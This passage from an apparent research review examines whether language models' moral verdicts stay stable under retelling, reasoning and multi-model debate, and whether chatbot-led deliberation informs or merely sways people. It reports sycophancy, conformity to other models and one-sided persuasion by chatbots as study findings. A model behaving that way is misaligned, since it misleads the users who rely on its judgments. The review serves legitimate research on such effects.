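The third row of the table shows that a model can be consistent in one way and inconsistent in another. For example, a model might side with Ruth when she says she wants to withdraw from the job at the water company, then side with the rejected applicant when he describes the same events. Changing the narrator shows that the model has no settled view of the case, but swapping the order of "she may withdraw" and "she may not" would not reveal the problem.

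The experiment rewarded persuasive arguments rather than agreement among answers to different questions, so it doesn't refute Qiu and colleagues. It also used only one small model, with one run of each version of the training. A direct test would optimize a model's answers to both parties' accounts together, with a lower score for siding with both, and then check whether the model improved at something the training hadn't rewarded, such as interpreting fables.

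### From a model's preferences to a person's

Even if a model ranks 500 outcomes without any cycles, we still know almost nothing about what Ruth would want if she were consistent. The ranking reflects the model's training, which developers can change. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to answer like a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91%. The model's preferences before and after this training could not both match Ruth's, and a consistency test would not show which, if either, did.

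A model that knew all of Ruth's current preferences still could not work out from the axioms alone what she would prefer if her preferences were consistent. Suppose that, among the three jobs, she prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Reversing any one of these preferences would make them consistent, but each reversal puts a different job at the top. A method that has the model pick the most coherent ranking would choose among the three resulting rankings by what people in the model's training text tend to want.

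Tests on models are more useful for trying out a procedure before using it on people. They have already shown that reasoning can remove inconsistencies on some subjects but not others, and that training can make verdicts stable without making them impartial. People may respond differently, but an experimenter who asks Ruth to reconsider her choices now has reason to vary the narrator as well as the order of the options.

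A model could also search several hundred of Ruth's own answers for circular preferences, which would take her a long time by hand. Some people keep their choices when they see such a conflict, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, so the model should show her the conflict without suggesting how to resolve it.

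## How models' moral judgments change under reflection and debate

Consistency tests compare a model's answers at one point in time. Reflective equilibrium also requires that judgments settle, so that further reflection no longer changes them. Researchers can test this by asking a model to judge a moral case, having it reconsider or debate with other models, and then asking it to judge the case again. If the judgments settle, researchers can check whether different kinds of reflection or debate lead to the same judgments.

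### Verdicts that change with the telling

A model may change its verdict for reasons that have nothing to do with reflection, so these tests need a baseline. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers who was at fault. Four models from late 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or withheld judgment. The researchers then altered the text or the procedure but kept the underlying conflict the same:

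| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical requests) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark added | 10.8% |
| Retold in the first person, outside the forum's format | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions to give a verdict | 55.0% |

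(The system prompt is a separate text in which developers tell a model how to behave.)

Trivial edits may have had a small effect, even though they seem to change no more verdicts than chance does, because the two rows are not quite comparable. The first row, for chance, counts a dilemma if any of three answers differed. The second, for trivial edits, compares a single new answer with the model's usual one, and chance alone would produce fewer differences that way.

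Retelling the story clearly had a larger effect. The first-person version kept the same narrator and still changed 21.3% of verdicts, so the effect does not necessarily show that models side with whoever is speaking. Both retellings also removed the forum's vocabulary and conventions, which may matter more than replacing "I" with "the main person".

The persuasive remarks sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect. In one dilemma, a man whose girlfriend gets anxious from caffeine had questioned her decision to drink tea. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all the dilemmas, this kind of self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, whereas sycophancy alone would have lowered it.

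Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that procedure matters more than anything else they varied, but their figures probably exaggerate the difference. They tested procedures on 100 dilemmas chosen to represent four verdicts equally. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable. Changes to the text reversed only 8.9% of them, compared with 50.6% of verdicts that blamed everyone. The 55% in the last row also includes some classification errors, because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice, and two human annotators agreed on only 66% of such verdicts.

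### Reconsidering alone

Verdicts also depended on such details in models that reason before they answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of these, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and the models changed 19.4% of their verdicts. When a model re-checked its reasoning under all three procedures, its verdicts agreed across procedures 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it re-checked under none. Different models tended to re-check the same dilemmas, so the difficulty of a dilemma probably explains both the re-checking and the changes, and the result doesn't show that re-checking makes a model less stable.

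A cleaner comparison tests the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) did this with five models in use in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model judged 100 scenarios, ranging from trolley problems to human embryo editing. Depending on the model, reasoning changed 1% to 9% of the verdicts. It more often changed the ethical theory the model named as its basis, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

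When Madur repeated the same request three times, verdicts varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the theories the models named varied on 4 to 22. Both effects of reasoning are close to what repetition alone might produce, so they are weak evidence that the models keep their verdicts and look for new justifications. The amount of reasoning also differed greatly between models. Claude wrote 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, and Qwen3.5 wrote 2,639.

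Reasoning also seemed to make the models agree more. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed about them without reasoning, so some of that disagreement would probably have disappeared on any second attempt. Similarly, four of the 79 scenarios with unanimous verdicts had one dissenting model after reasoning.

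In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning produces a new answer or only defends one the model has already chosen. They gave three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, questions about facts, values and safety. After a model answered, they asked it to reconsider and made it choose again before it could write any reasoning. They then compared this forced choice with the answer the model gave when it could reason first.

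When a model kept its original answer, the forced choice matched that answer 97–99% of the time, so the written reasoning mostly supported an answer that was already in place. When a model reconsidered alone and changed its answer, the forced choice matched the new answer only 13–35% of the time, depending on the model, so most of these changes emerged while the model was writing. Reasoning can therefore change a model's answer, but these results do not show that the new answer is better.

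*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studies models that judge an action wrong but choose it when a situation puts pressure on them. Thinking about what was morally at stake brought the choices of OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 closer to the models' own judgments. It did so more than a non-moral writing task of the same length, so length alone does not explain the effect. In OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect. Closer agreement with a model's own earlier judgment is a modest kind of improvement, because that judgment may be mistaken.

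### A thousand dilemmas in debate

In a debate, a model also sees other models' verdicts and arguments. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used the 1,000 dilemmas from early 2025 that most divided the forum's readers. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated them, usually in pairs. All three models date from early 2025 and did not reason before answering. They were instructed to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to change their verdicts merely to reach agreement.

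In the simultaneous debates, both models gave a verdict and a short explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. The table shows how often each model changed its first verdict, as a share of all 1,000 dilemmas:

| Debate | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 3.1% | 28.2% | – |
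| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.6% | – | 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | – | 34.1% | 33.3% |

These percentages understate the difference because they include the 66.1% of dilemmas on which GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed immediately and had nothing to debate. On the rest, Claude changed its verdict about 83% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 9%.

In the sequential debates, the models answered in turn, so the second read the first one's response before giving its first verdict. GPT-4.1 behaved very differently in this format. Nearly 90% of its debates with Claude ended in agreement within one round when Claude went first, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 went first.

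### Inertia and conformity

To describe both kinds of debate with one formula, Sachdeva and van Nuenen give every possible verdict a score:

score = θ + φ + α × (1 if it was the model's last verdict, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × (times it appeared in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (times it has appeared in this round)

The probability of each verdict is proportional to *e* raised to its score, so adding 1 to a score multiplies the odds of that verdict by about 2.7. The terms have the following meanings:

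- θ is the model's general leaning towards a verdict. GPT-4.1, for example, cleared the narrator in more than three-quarters of dilemmas.
- φ is the pull of the particular dilemma. Without this term, two models that agreed because a case was easy would look as if one had followed the other.
- α is inertia, the extra weight a model gives to a verdict because it gave that verdict in the previous round.
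- γ₁ and γ₂ are conformity, the extra weight a verdict gains each time it has appeared in earlier rounds or has already appeared in the current one. In simultaneous debates nobody has yet spoken in the current round, so γ₂ plays no part.

The researchers estimated these terms from the debates. Expressed as multiples of the odds, the results are:

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
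|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia (α) | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| Conformity to earlier rounds (γ₁) | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Conformity within the round (γ₂) | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

If a model is equally inclined to blame the narrator or the other party, seeing another model blame the narrator makes GPT-4.1 much more likely to do the same, but barely affects Claude. The chance of blaming the narrator rather than the other party rises from 50% to 90% for GPT-4.1 and to 51% for Claude. If GPT-4.1 has instead already blamed the narrator itself, the chance that it will do so again is 89% from inertia alone. GPT-4.1 therefore tends to follow the first verdict it encounters, whether another model's or its own.

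Each model's conformity figure is an average over its debate partners, so it hides how the model responds to each one. Claude's figure is 1.03, but reading GPT-4.1's response seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree. The two models agreed immediately on 66.1% of dilemmas when neither could see the other's verdict, but on only 40% when Claude answered second.

These results are evidence against order independence. In three-way debates the models agreed on almost every dilemma, but their verdict depended on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group judged the narrator not to blame in over 70% of dilemmas, and this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. If Ruth asked such a panel whether she may withdraw her acceptance of the water company's job, the answer could depend on the order in which the models spoke.

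The prompt's wording also affected how often GPT-4.1 and Gemini agreed. The share of their debates that ended without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% when the prompt gave agreement the same weight as correctness, and rose to 23.9% when the models were instructed to concentrate on convincing their opponent. Gemini cleared the narrator in about 27% of dilemmas when judging alone, but in about 51% in the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had seen an opponent's response. The debate setting alone seems to have changed its standards.

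### Persuasion, conformity and sycophancy

When debaters reached agreement, the values in their explanations also became more alike. For example, Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's appeals to personal autonomy. The arguments may have persuaded them, but a model that simply copies a verdict may also copy the justification. Conversely, because every verdict came with an explanation, the conformity measured by the formula may include persuasion by reasons. The researchers also did not ask the models to answer again without an opponent, so some changes may have come from being asked twice.

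Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran the control that these debates lack. Five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Where the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its own first answer:

| What the model saw before answering again | Answers that changed |
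|---|---|
| Nothing new | 37.0% |
| The other copies' answers | 46.9% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Most of the change thus occurred without any outside influence. Among the answers that had stayed the same when the model reconsidered alone, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer when the model saw only the bare answers. This is conformity, since the model had received no reasons. A further 14.9% switched only when the model also saw the reasoning. These are the best candidates for persuasion, but 166 of them replaced a right answer with a wrong one and only 146 did the reverse. (The remaining 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.)

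Debate did not improve the group's decision either. A majority vote was right on 77.35% of all the questions, both after the copies had read each other's reasoning and after each had reconsidered alone. Conformity sometimes helped, however. When at least one other copy had the right answer, models switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, once the researchers had adjusted for how many copies supported each answer.

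Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found even less sign of persuasion in a panel of seven models, most of them from 2025 and 2026, that judged whether computer programs were correct. After one round of debate, unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Unanimity rose about 80% as much when the models reconsidered with no information about the other judges, and about 92% as much when they were shown only the others' verdicts. It rose 69% as much even when they were shown random verdicts with stock justifications.

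The wording of a request to think again can also affect how often a model changes its answers. Starting from the same earlier answers, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of them when Hao and colleagues asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when they told it to reconsider. The instruction to reconsider may lead to more careful reasoning, but it may also signal that the user thinks the first answer was wrong, and changing an answer for that reason would be a form of sycophancy.

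Batra and colleagues found more support for persuasion. In their tests, other models' reasoning generally influenced a model more than their bare answers did, though this varied by model. When a model changed its answer in a debate, its forced choice after reading the others' messages, but before writing its explanation, already matched the new answer 49–65% of the time, much more often than when it reconsidered alone. The explanation is therefore poor evidence of what changed the model's mind, though the arguments it had just read may still have done so.

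But a model that responds to reasoning can still be swayed by bad arguments. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) proposes a stricter criterion, that changes of position should depend on the validity of the arguments, not on the speakers' confidence or the size of the majority. Researchers can check this on factual questions, where the answers are known. On these questions, Batra and colleagues found that debate raised the rate of unanimous errors by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with solitary reconsideration.

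Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so an experimenter would have to vary the strength of the arguments, as Paxton, Ungar and Greene did with human readers. The model would first reconsider its answer alone, then reconsider it after seeing a verdict with no argument. Next it would read the same verdict with a strong argument and, in a separate run, with a weak argument of equal length. The results would be evidence that reasons persuaded the model only if the strong argument changed more answers than the weak one. To detect sycophancy, the experimenter would attribute the same text to the user in some runs and to a third party in others.

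### Alone and in company

Even if a debate settles on a verdict, a model reflecting alone may reach a different one. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, rate how acceptable it is to harm one person to help several others. Each model rated the dilemmas alone, and then copies of it discussed them in pairs or threes for six rounds. After discussion, all six gave higher acceptability ratings to direct, personal harm, such as pushing someone to their death to save five people. Their ratings of less direct harm, such as pulling a lever, did not change significantly.

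The same model reached different judgments alone than in a group of identical copies, which brought no new information or expertise to the discussion. This looks like a failure of the convergence hypothesis, but the groups had six rounds to think, and the prompt told them to work towards a shared judgment. Giving the solitary model six rounds as well would make the comparison fairer. Human groups also become more willing to accept such harm, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues find that the models changed for other reasons. Some gave less weight to moral rules, and others became more impartial between strangers and people they know.

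Translating a dilemma can also change a model's judgment of it. In *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 13 open models often judged the same dilemmas differently in different languages, although the reasoning they gave was broadly similar.

### Reflective equilibrium as a training procedure

Reflection and debate both test whether an initial verdict should stand. Reflective equilibrium also allows the principles behind the verdict to change. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) proposes that developers use a version of this method to decide which values a model should follow. The "wide" version, which the philosopher Norman Daniels developed from Rawls's, adds background theories, such as findings about cognitive bias, to the judgments and principles. These theories are supported independently of the moral judgments they help to assess.

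Brophy's main target is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, the constitution, and then learns from the revisions. Brophy objects that the method does not use the answers to correct the principles. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) also corrects only the answers. It trains models to reflect on whatever principles they receive, and a judging model preferred their answers to the untrained model's in up to 94.7% of comparisons. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to follow unfamiliar principles, but the method gives the model no way to identify a bad principle.

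Brophy's alternative has four phases:

1. Developers draft principles with the help of experts, the public and existing documents, such as declarations of human rights.
2. People from different backgrounds judge how the model should behave in particular cases, and developers compare these judgments with the principles.
3. Developers examine both the principles and the judgments in the light of ethical theories, law, psychology and research on bias.
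4. Where these conflict, developers revise whichever is least credible, then test the result on new cases.

Suppose the constitution says that people must keep their word, but nearly all the judges in the second phase think Ruth may withdraw if the water company has not yet acted on her acceptance. One-way training would teach the model to tell her she may not withdraw. Under Brophy's procedure, developers could instead narrow the principle, unless they found that the way her story was told had swayed the judges.

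Brophy suggests measuring progress with a coherence score, based on software that detects contradictions among the model's judgments, the principles and the background theories. Developers would also compare the ratings that their training system predicts with new ratings from people who look for the model's failures. A growing gap would mean the system was moving away from equilibrium. Brophy regards any equilibrium as provisional, since a new case can always upset it.

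A high coherence score would be too weak a test by itself, because developers could achieve one by discarding every awkward judgment or by adopting a principle so vague that it contradicts nothing. A stricter test would have three requirements. A full review of cases and principles would have to produce no more revisions than repeating the questions does. The final principles would have to predict people's judgments about cases not used in the process. Developers would also have to reach much the same principles when they started again from different cases, in a different order.

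Because models' current verdicts are unstable, a developer who uses them as starting points could first leave out those that change when someone repeats the question or retells the story, just as Rawls leaves out hesitant judgments. Repeating the question takes little effort, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the dilemmas on which a model's repeated answers varied were also those on which changes to the text most often altered its verdict. But this filter would remove many of the contested cases, where people most need guidance.

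The procedure might also reach several equilibria. Brophy accepts this and would compare them by their scope, simplicity, explanatory power and fit with the evidence, or let different models follow different constitutions. But people who weigh simplicity and scope differently could choose different equilibria.

Brophy also denies that the model would be in reflective equilibrium. In his view, it produces outputs but has no convictions, and the developers do the reflecting. A successful run would therefore show which principles the human participants could accept after revision, and the model's changes of verdict would mainly help them notice cases they had overlooked.

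## Experiments in which people discuss an issue with a chatbot

Experiments with real people avoid the problem of whether a simulation represents anyone. Researchers still have to find out whether talking to the chatbot informed participants, helped them think or merely swayed them. This is hard even if nobody has told the chatbot to persuade, because a chatbot that only answers Ruth's questions about the consultancy still selects which facts to mention and how much to emphasize them.

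### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues judge a chatbot's influence on people's opinions by comparing it with the effect of taking part in a deliberative poll. They take broadly similar shifts in opinion as some evidence that the chatbot's influence is beneficial, and a large difference as a reason for concern.

The 65 proposals came from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Three polls from the America in One Room series supplied proposals on taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The fourth was the American part of Meta's 2023 poll on how AI chatbots should behave.

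The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each of them to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, talked to the model, and rated the proposals again. About three-quarters discussed their topic and were encouraged to explore their own views and treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. The models' only standing instruction in these conversations was not to reveal their name or maker. The remaining quarter, the control group, talked about travel. This group was especially important for the proposals about chatbots, because merely using a chatbot might change someone's opinion of how chatbots should behave.

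For each proposal, the researchers calculated the average shift in support among people who had discussed it with a chatbot and the average shift in the original poll. They then tested whether the proposals that gained more support in the polls also gained more in the conversations. This test compares the pattern of shifts across proposals, not their size. Suppose that in a poll, support rose by 1 point for nuclear power, stayed the same for hydropower and fell by 1 point for cash grants. Conversations that shifted support for the same proposals by +0.3, 0 and −0.3 would match the poll perfectly, although the shifts are much smaller. So would shifts of +0.6, +0.3 and 0, although support for cash grants no longer falls.

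The association was significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). It also held when the researchers looked separately at people from different parties or with different initial opinions. In the travel group, they found no significant association for either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

This is good evidence that discussing a topic with a chatbot moves average opinion in roughly the direction that a poll does, though two features of the design make it weaker than you would expect from the number of participants. The travel group was only about a third as large as the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and an association was harder to detect. A direct test of whether the two groups' associations differ would be more convincing. The 65 proposals also overlap. For example, three of them recommend ranked-choice voting for local,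 state and congressional elections, and someone who comes to favour one will probably favour all three.

### Opinions that spread out instead of converging

The polls had brought people's opinions closer together, but the conversations did not. The standard deviation of opinions, which measures their spread, rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the original polling. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but grew by 0.03 after the conversations, which is indistinguishable from no change.

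The increase in spread is less certain than the lack of convergence. The increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so some of it may come from asking people the same questions twice.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible explanation but did not test it. If a chatbot encourages both supporters and opponents of a wealth tax, they may become more confident and move further apart. Another possible explanation is that people converge in polls because they meet one another, in which case even a chatbot that never flattered anyone would not reproduce that convergence.

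Either way, the difference matters for the convergence hypothesis, which is that different routes of reflection lead the same person to the same preference. Polls and chatbots can raise average support for the same proposals even if an individual Democrat or Republican would end up with a different opinion after one than after the other.

### Similar shifts with different causes

Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar average shifts can also have different causes. In a blog post about the benchmark, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*) add that a chatbot might move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. For example, people in a poll might turn against monthly cash grants after discussing their cost, while people talking to a chatbot might do so because it exaggerated the cost. The benchmark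 would score the two shifts as a match.

Reading the conversations would not fully show which arguments mattered. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment reveals the effect of being assigned to a conversation, but not the effect of what people say in it. Participants shape their own conversations, so a therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same chatbot will have very different ones. If the people who asked about costs changed their minds most, they may have been more open to changing them from the start. To isolate the effect of cost information, researchers would have to randomize whether the chatbot brings it up.

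### Whether a poll deserves to be the standard

The case for using polls is that people who disagree about the minimum wage can still agree on a fair way to discuss it, so nobody has to decide beforehand which opinions a chatbot should encourage. Participants also learn facts and hear from opponents, and Hewitt and colleagues think participants change their minds mainly because of reasons they accept.

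But someone still has to choose the experts and write the briefing, and the researchers acknowledge that no choice is free of bias. They also note that the method comes from Western liberal democracies and that its results go out of date. They left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A chatbot might also inform people better than the poll did and score lower as a result. Kroner Dale and colleagues add that the comparison assumes another random sample of citizens would have shifted similarly.

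Some of the shifts in the 2019 poll, most of which faded within ten months, may have happened because participants liked the other members of their group. If so, a chatbot that reproduced only the effect of the reasons given in the discussion would produce different results from the poll, and this difference would count in the chatbot's favor.

For these reasons, the researchers do not want developers to train models to match the polls. A model trained that way could learn to push people towards the known results by whatever means worked. They treat a correlation near or below zero as a warning to investigate, which is much easier to defend. They plan to screen new models with simulated users, and to run experiments on people only when a simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to validate the simulated users against experimental data, and the plan depends on this because personas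 have so far reproduced changes of opinion poorly.

### A chatbot that only asks questions

The chatbots in DeliberationBench could supply facts and arguments as well as prompt reflection, so its results do not separate the effect of information from that of reflection. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, came closer to testing reflection by itself. They gave 1,173 Americans a short neutral briefing on one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. If they asked it for facts, it told them to look these up themselves. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed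 the policy online in groups of three.

Participants rated the policy from 1 to 7 at each stage:

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average shift before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average shift from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the group's range during the discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

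The video was unrelated to the policy, so the 17.4% roughly indicates how many people change a rating without being prompted to reflect. Talking to the chatbot added about 13 percentage points. By the end, however, all three groups had moved by about the same amount and in the same average direction. Li and colleagues infer that the chatbot led people to change their opinions sooner without steering them. The figures are consistent with this, but all the participants finished with the same kind of group discussion, which may have hidden differences between the earlier stages.

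The last row of the table may help explain why opinions did not converge in DeliberationBench. Opinions converged during discussion whether people had reflected with a chatbot, reflected alone or watched a video. But writing alone left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. Meeting other people therefore seems to be an important reason why polls reduce polarization.

The chatbot also improved the discussions. About 62% of the groups that had used it scored higher for discussion quality than the median group that had watched the video. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Gemma 4, the language model that had guided the reflection, also scored the discussions, so its scores may be biased towards a style it had encouraged. The researchers checked these scores against another model's and, for a sample of 108 messages, against human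 judgments.

### Reflective dialogue for finding out what people value

A chatbot can also ask questions in order to learn a person's values, as in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* by Blair, Larson and Law (2025). In their first study, 21 people decided what counts as respectful behaviour in a simple computer game, in which four characters each own an orchard and one of them goes around picking apples. The dialogue had four steps:

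1. The system sorted recordings of the game into groups of similar ones and showed the participant a typical recording from each group. The participant judged whether the character was being respectful and explained why.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features the participant was relying on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard. It also suggested features the participant had not mentioned.
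3. The participant said which of these mattered. Anyone whose idea of respect had changed could go back and revise the earlier judgments.
4. The system asked about the recording it was least sure of. If the model gave probabilities of 55% for "respectful" and 45% for "disrespectful", its uncertainty was 1 − (0.55 − 0.45), or 0.9. At 95% and 5%, it was 0.1.

The model then used the whole dialogue to predict the participant's judgments of new recordings. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, was 68%. A version given judgments and explanations but no reflective dialogue reached 59%, and guessing would give 50%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, although with so few people the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

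People's judgments after reflection were therefore easier to predict from the reflective dialogue. This does not show that reflection improved the judgments, or even that it changed many of them. Participants judged the new cases only after the dialogue, so there are no earlier judgments to compare them with. Only seven of the 21 participants in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, revised their definitions.

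The model may have predicted better because the dialogue gave it more information about each person. The dialogue may also have changed the judgments the model was trying to predict. In interviews, several participants said that the suggested features had led them to reconsider what respect meant. If the model suggests that picking up litter is respectful and a participant adopts the idea, her later judgments will be easier to predict. To separate discovering preferences from influencing them, researchers could randomly vary which features the model suggests. If people come to value whichever features were suggested to them, the dialogue is creating preferences more than uncovering them.

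The dialogue also wasn't always the best way to predict people's judgments. In the driving study, a small conventional program that learned from 30 of a participant's own answers reached 79% accuracy. A similar program reached only 59% in the orchard study, where people disagreed more about what mattered. A dialogue seems most useful when people's values differ and there are few answers to learn from. The language model is several years old, and a current one might predict better from the same conversation.

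### Machines that help groups agree

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an influential experiment on group discussion (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group wrote opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and criticized a draft statement before seeing a revised one, as in the discussions that Jarrett and colleagues used. One model drafted many candidates for each statement, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in an election and showed the group the winner.

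The research involved 5,734 people, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary, *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in groups that used the machine, but not in groups that talked without a mediator.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) look back on the project in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They report that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. An analysis found no sign that bias in the statements had caused the changes of opinion. They also point out that participants never spoke to one another. This spares people the pressure to please the group, but may keep them from developing trust and empathy.

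*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites two objections to the goal itself. Volpe argues that deliberation should not aim at consensus, even on Habermas's own theory, and Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimize already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for. For research on idealized preferences, the problem is that people can endorse a well-written compromise without having come to want it. The experiment measured participants' opinions separately from their approval of the statement, and the opinions did converge. But as with the polls, convergence alone does not show that the opinions improved.

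Later experiments let people talk to one another while a model facilitated. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to decide how to divide real donations among charities. Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high without it. Most participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but it did not make participation more balanced.

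The facilitators also affected where the money went. Two versions reduced the Global Fund for Women's share by 5.5 and 3.8 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator. The researchers think this sometimes happens because a facilitator repeats an unusual proposal and makes it seem more established. They had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated, but it shows how a seemingly neutral summary could shift a preference without giving anyone a new reason.

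In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a task with a right answer to test whether facilitation improves decisions. Groups of three chose among job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. An LLM facilitator, which was not told who the best candidate was, summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. The share of groups that chose correctly rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

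Better use of information probably explains only part of this gain. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so a facilitator that merely encouraged agreement would also have raised the score. Facilitated groups were in fact much more likely to be unanimous. Members revealed more of their private information about the best candidate when the facilitator wrote to the whole group (2.3 facts on average, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator). Accuracy rose just as much when it wrote to members privately, although they revealed only 1.9 facts on average, and the difference from 1.7 could be due to chance.

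### Four signs that a shift is an improvement

Most questions about what people should want have no known right answer, so researchers need indirect evidence that a person's judgment has improved. Four signs are useful, though each can also appear without any improvement.

**Knowledge gained.** If a conversation has informed Ruth, she should be able to answer questions about the two jobs that she could not answer before. Chatbots do reasonably well on this measure. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned as much as people who used a search engine. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that ChatGPT users learned more about crime rates and vaccine safety than people without any help, and about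 as much as people who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot that could consult the official guide to the 2024 referendums. Those voters answered detailed questions better than people who used an ordinary digital guide, and were less overconfident.

However, knowledge gains do not rule out one-sided influence. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people learned just as much when researchers had prompted the chatbot to be persuasive. The facts someone learns can all be true and still favour the same side. A quiz should therefore include facts that favour each side, and researchers should check whether opinions shift as the newly learned facts would suggest.

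**Stability weeks later.** A shift that reflects Ruth's settled judgment should last longer than the mood of the conversation, but many shifts fade. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy, and only a slight increase in warmth towards Republicans remained a week later. Most of the effect fades even when the chatbot is meant to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), it fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

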